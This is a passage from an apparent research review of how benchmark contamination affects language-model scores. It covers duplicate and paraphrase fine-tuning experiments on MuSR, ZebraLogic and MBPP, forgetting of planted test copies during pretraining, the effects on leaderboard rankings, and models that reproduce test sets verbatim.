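| Benchmark and control | Training data | Seen items | Unseen items | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | No fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
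| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| | Close non-duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | No fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| | Close non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP, HumanEval | No fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
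| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Close non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, duplicates added about 20 points to both halves. Having a copy of a particular mystery made no difference, so the model must have learned something about how to solve this kind of mystery. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain reached other items of the same benchmark but not the control, TrueDetective. The control is weak evidence, however, since Olmo 3 scored only slightly above chance on it.

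*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) would class the gain on unseen items as an effect of domain-level contamination, in which the training data comes from roughly the same distribution as the test. This category is even broader than semantic duplication and would include training on one random half of a benchmark and testing on the other.

Much of the MuSR gain may come from imitating the teacher's reasoning. The teacher, Opus 4.5, solves 91.6% of the mysteries. When a weaker teacher that solves 84.0% wrote the solutions instead, the fine-tuned models reached only about 82%.

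The close non-duplicates barely changed the MuSR score, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as evidence that similarity of topic isn't enough to raise scores. But the highest cosine between a MuSR item and any passage in the Olmo data was only about 0.4, and no passage resembled a MuSR mystery. A stricter control would use newly generated mysteries that don't correspond to any test item. The unseen half comes close to this, and its gain suggests new mysteries would help just as much.

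Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic. Paraphrased puzzles added about 2 points on the seen half and nothing on the unseen half. Puzzles that had also been reordered and moved to a new subject, such as shapes instead of colours, lowered accuracy by almost 9 points, possibly because the worked solutions changed along with the puzzles and became too different from the test. The results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark.

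On MBPP, exact duplicates added 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. HumanEval, the control, gained 11.7 points from them, more than either half of MBPP, which doesn't fit the pattern of shallow generalisation. The semantic duplicates included several different solutions to each task, with a comment above every line of code, so they may simply have been good teaching material. The standard errors are about 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences could be chance.

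### A dose of four in 10,000

Real training data contains far fewer duplicates than these fine-tuning sets. To estimate how common they are, Spiesberger and colleagues used the random samples from the closest 0.1% of passages. For MBPP, about 40% of the sampled passages were semantic duplicates, so they estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples (40% of 0.1%) duplicate any given MBPP task.

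They then mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate, replacing 500 of 10,000 examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They trained three models on this mixture for ten epochs. The table compares these models with models trained on the clean data.

| Model | Seen: clean | Seen: with duplicates | Unseen: clean | Unseen: with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 52.5% | 69.4% | 51.0% | 62.4% |
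| Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 73.6% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.3% | 77.6% | 63.3% | 74.7% |

The duplicates therefore added 10 to 11 points on mysteries that the models had not seen in any form. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, and the clean Olmo model scored little better than that. Halfway through training, the two Olmo models had scored about the same on unseen items. The gap opened later, partly because the clean model's score fell by 6.4 points.

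The weakest step is applying MBPP's rate to MuSR. The search found no MuSR duplicates, so the natural rate for MuSR in that data is about zero. The experiment shows what might happen if murder mysteries of this kind were as common in training data as beginners' Python exercises. Few benchmarks are likely to contain material that common. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, Olmo 3's two million fine-tuning examples would include about 800 duplicates of each MBPP task, and the 257 tasks together could account for up to 10% of the examples. By comparison, the search confirmed only 1,150 pairs for all 468 CodeForces problems.

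### Number of copies, model size and forgetting

The effect of exact copies is easier to measure, because researchers can plant a known number of them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven benchmarks. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla scaling rule. The table shows accuracy by the number of copies of each question in the training data.

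| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16. More copies raised every model's score, up to a ceiling of about 96%.

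Longer training on other text weakens the effect. With 12 copies of each question, the smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended amount of text, but gained nothing measurable at 15 times the recommended amount. Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies of benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, and this raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Many recent models train on more than ten times the recommended amount, so a few copies early in pretraining may have little effect on the finished model.

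Further training may not entirely remove the effect of heavy contamination. Bordt and colleagues found that even 144 copies of a test question could be forgotten, but *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same questions and found that the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after similar further training.

Fine-tuning can also bring back a contamination effect that seems to have vanished. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets into the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. By the end of this training, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After both were fine-tuned on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contained no test items, the contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher in nearly every case.

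With supervised fine-tuning, the models' advantage was limited to the leaked benchmarks and grew with model size. With reinforcement learning, it also extended to related benchmarks, HumanEval and a modified version of GSM8K, and larger models carried over more of it. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in much larger ones.

### Do paraphrases have the same effect in pretraining?

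The studies that planted paraphrases in pretraining data, or tested models on paraphrases of leaked items, found much less transfer than the fine-tuning experiments did. *Hubble* (2025) reports that a single copy of a test item raised accuracy on three benchmarks, but training on paraphrases of MMLU questions didn't help models answer the originals. Models also improved little or not at all on unseen items from most of the contaminated benchmarks.

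Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found a similar limit for maths problems where the model has to write out a solution. They trained models on up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies, then rose sharply at around 100. But when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04%. Their largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without training on copies, so it had little mathematical ability to generalise from.

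Model size and the stage of training could both explain the difference from Yang and colleagues' results. They trained 13-billion-parameter models on reworded items concentrated at the end of training, without much further training on other text that could make the models forget them. A paraphrase in fine-tuning data is therefore probably more worrying than the same paraphrase among trillions of pretraining tokens.

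Singh tested whether a leak still helps a model when the test question changes. The experiment used 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could know only from training. Two versions of each model learned the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, so each task was tested on one version that had learned its fact and one that had not.

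Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by 2.8 to 10.3 points on reworded or restructured tasks. Model size had no consistent effect, as Gemma 4 31B gained more than Mistral 7B on database queries but less on Python. The changed tasks still depended on the same fact, so the result shows that a model can use a memorised answer when the question changes, but not that training on a paraphrase teaches it to solve the original.

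### Scores and rankings

Contamination can raise every model's score without changing which model is best. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on the original and paraphrased versions of four benchmarks. The models' rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test items scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases.

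This method can miss training on near-copies. Models trained on the paraphrased test scored 9.1 points lower on the original wording than on the paraphrases, so they looked clean. But they scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written questions. Xiao and Cheng also found that the ranking of the public models stayed fairly stable on new questions, with a correlation of 0.972, though most of those models date from 2023 and 2024.

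More recent models can differ greatly in how much of a test they have memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes giving four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them continue writing after their answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other test items that weren't in its input. Across many runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K word for word, with the reference answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

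When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The adjusted scores probably exaggerate the effect of memorisation, because a model might have solved some of those items anyway. On HumanEval, for example, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely far below its real ability. But the test counts only complete, verbatim copies, so it would miss any advantage a model gained from paraphrases.
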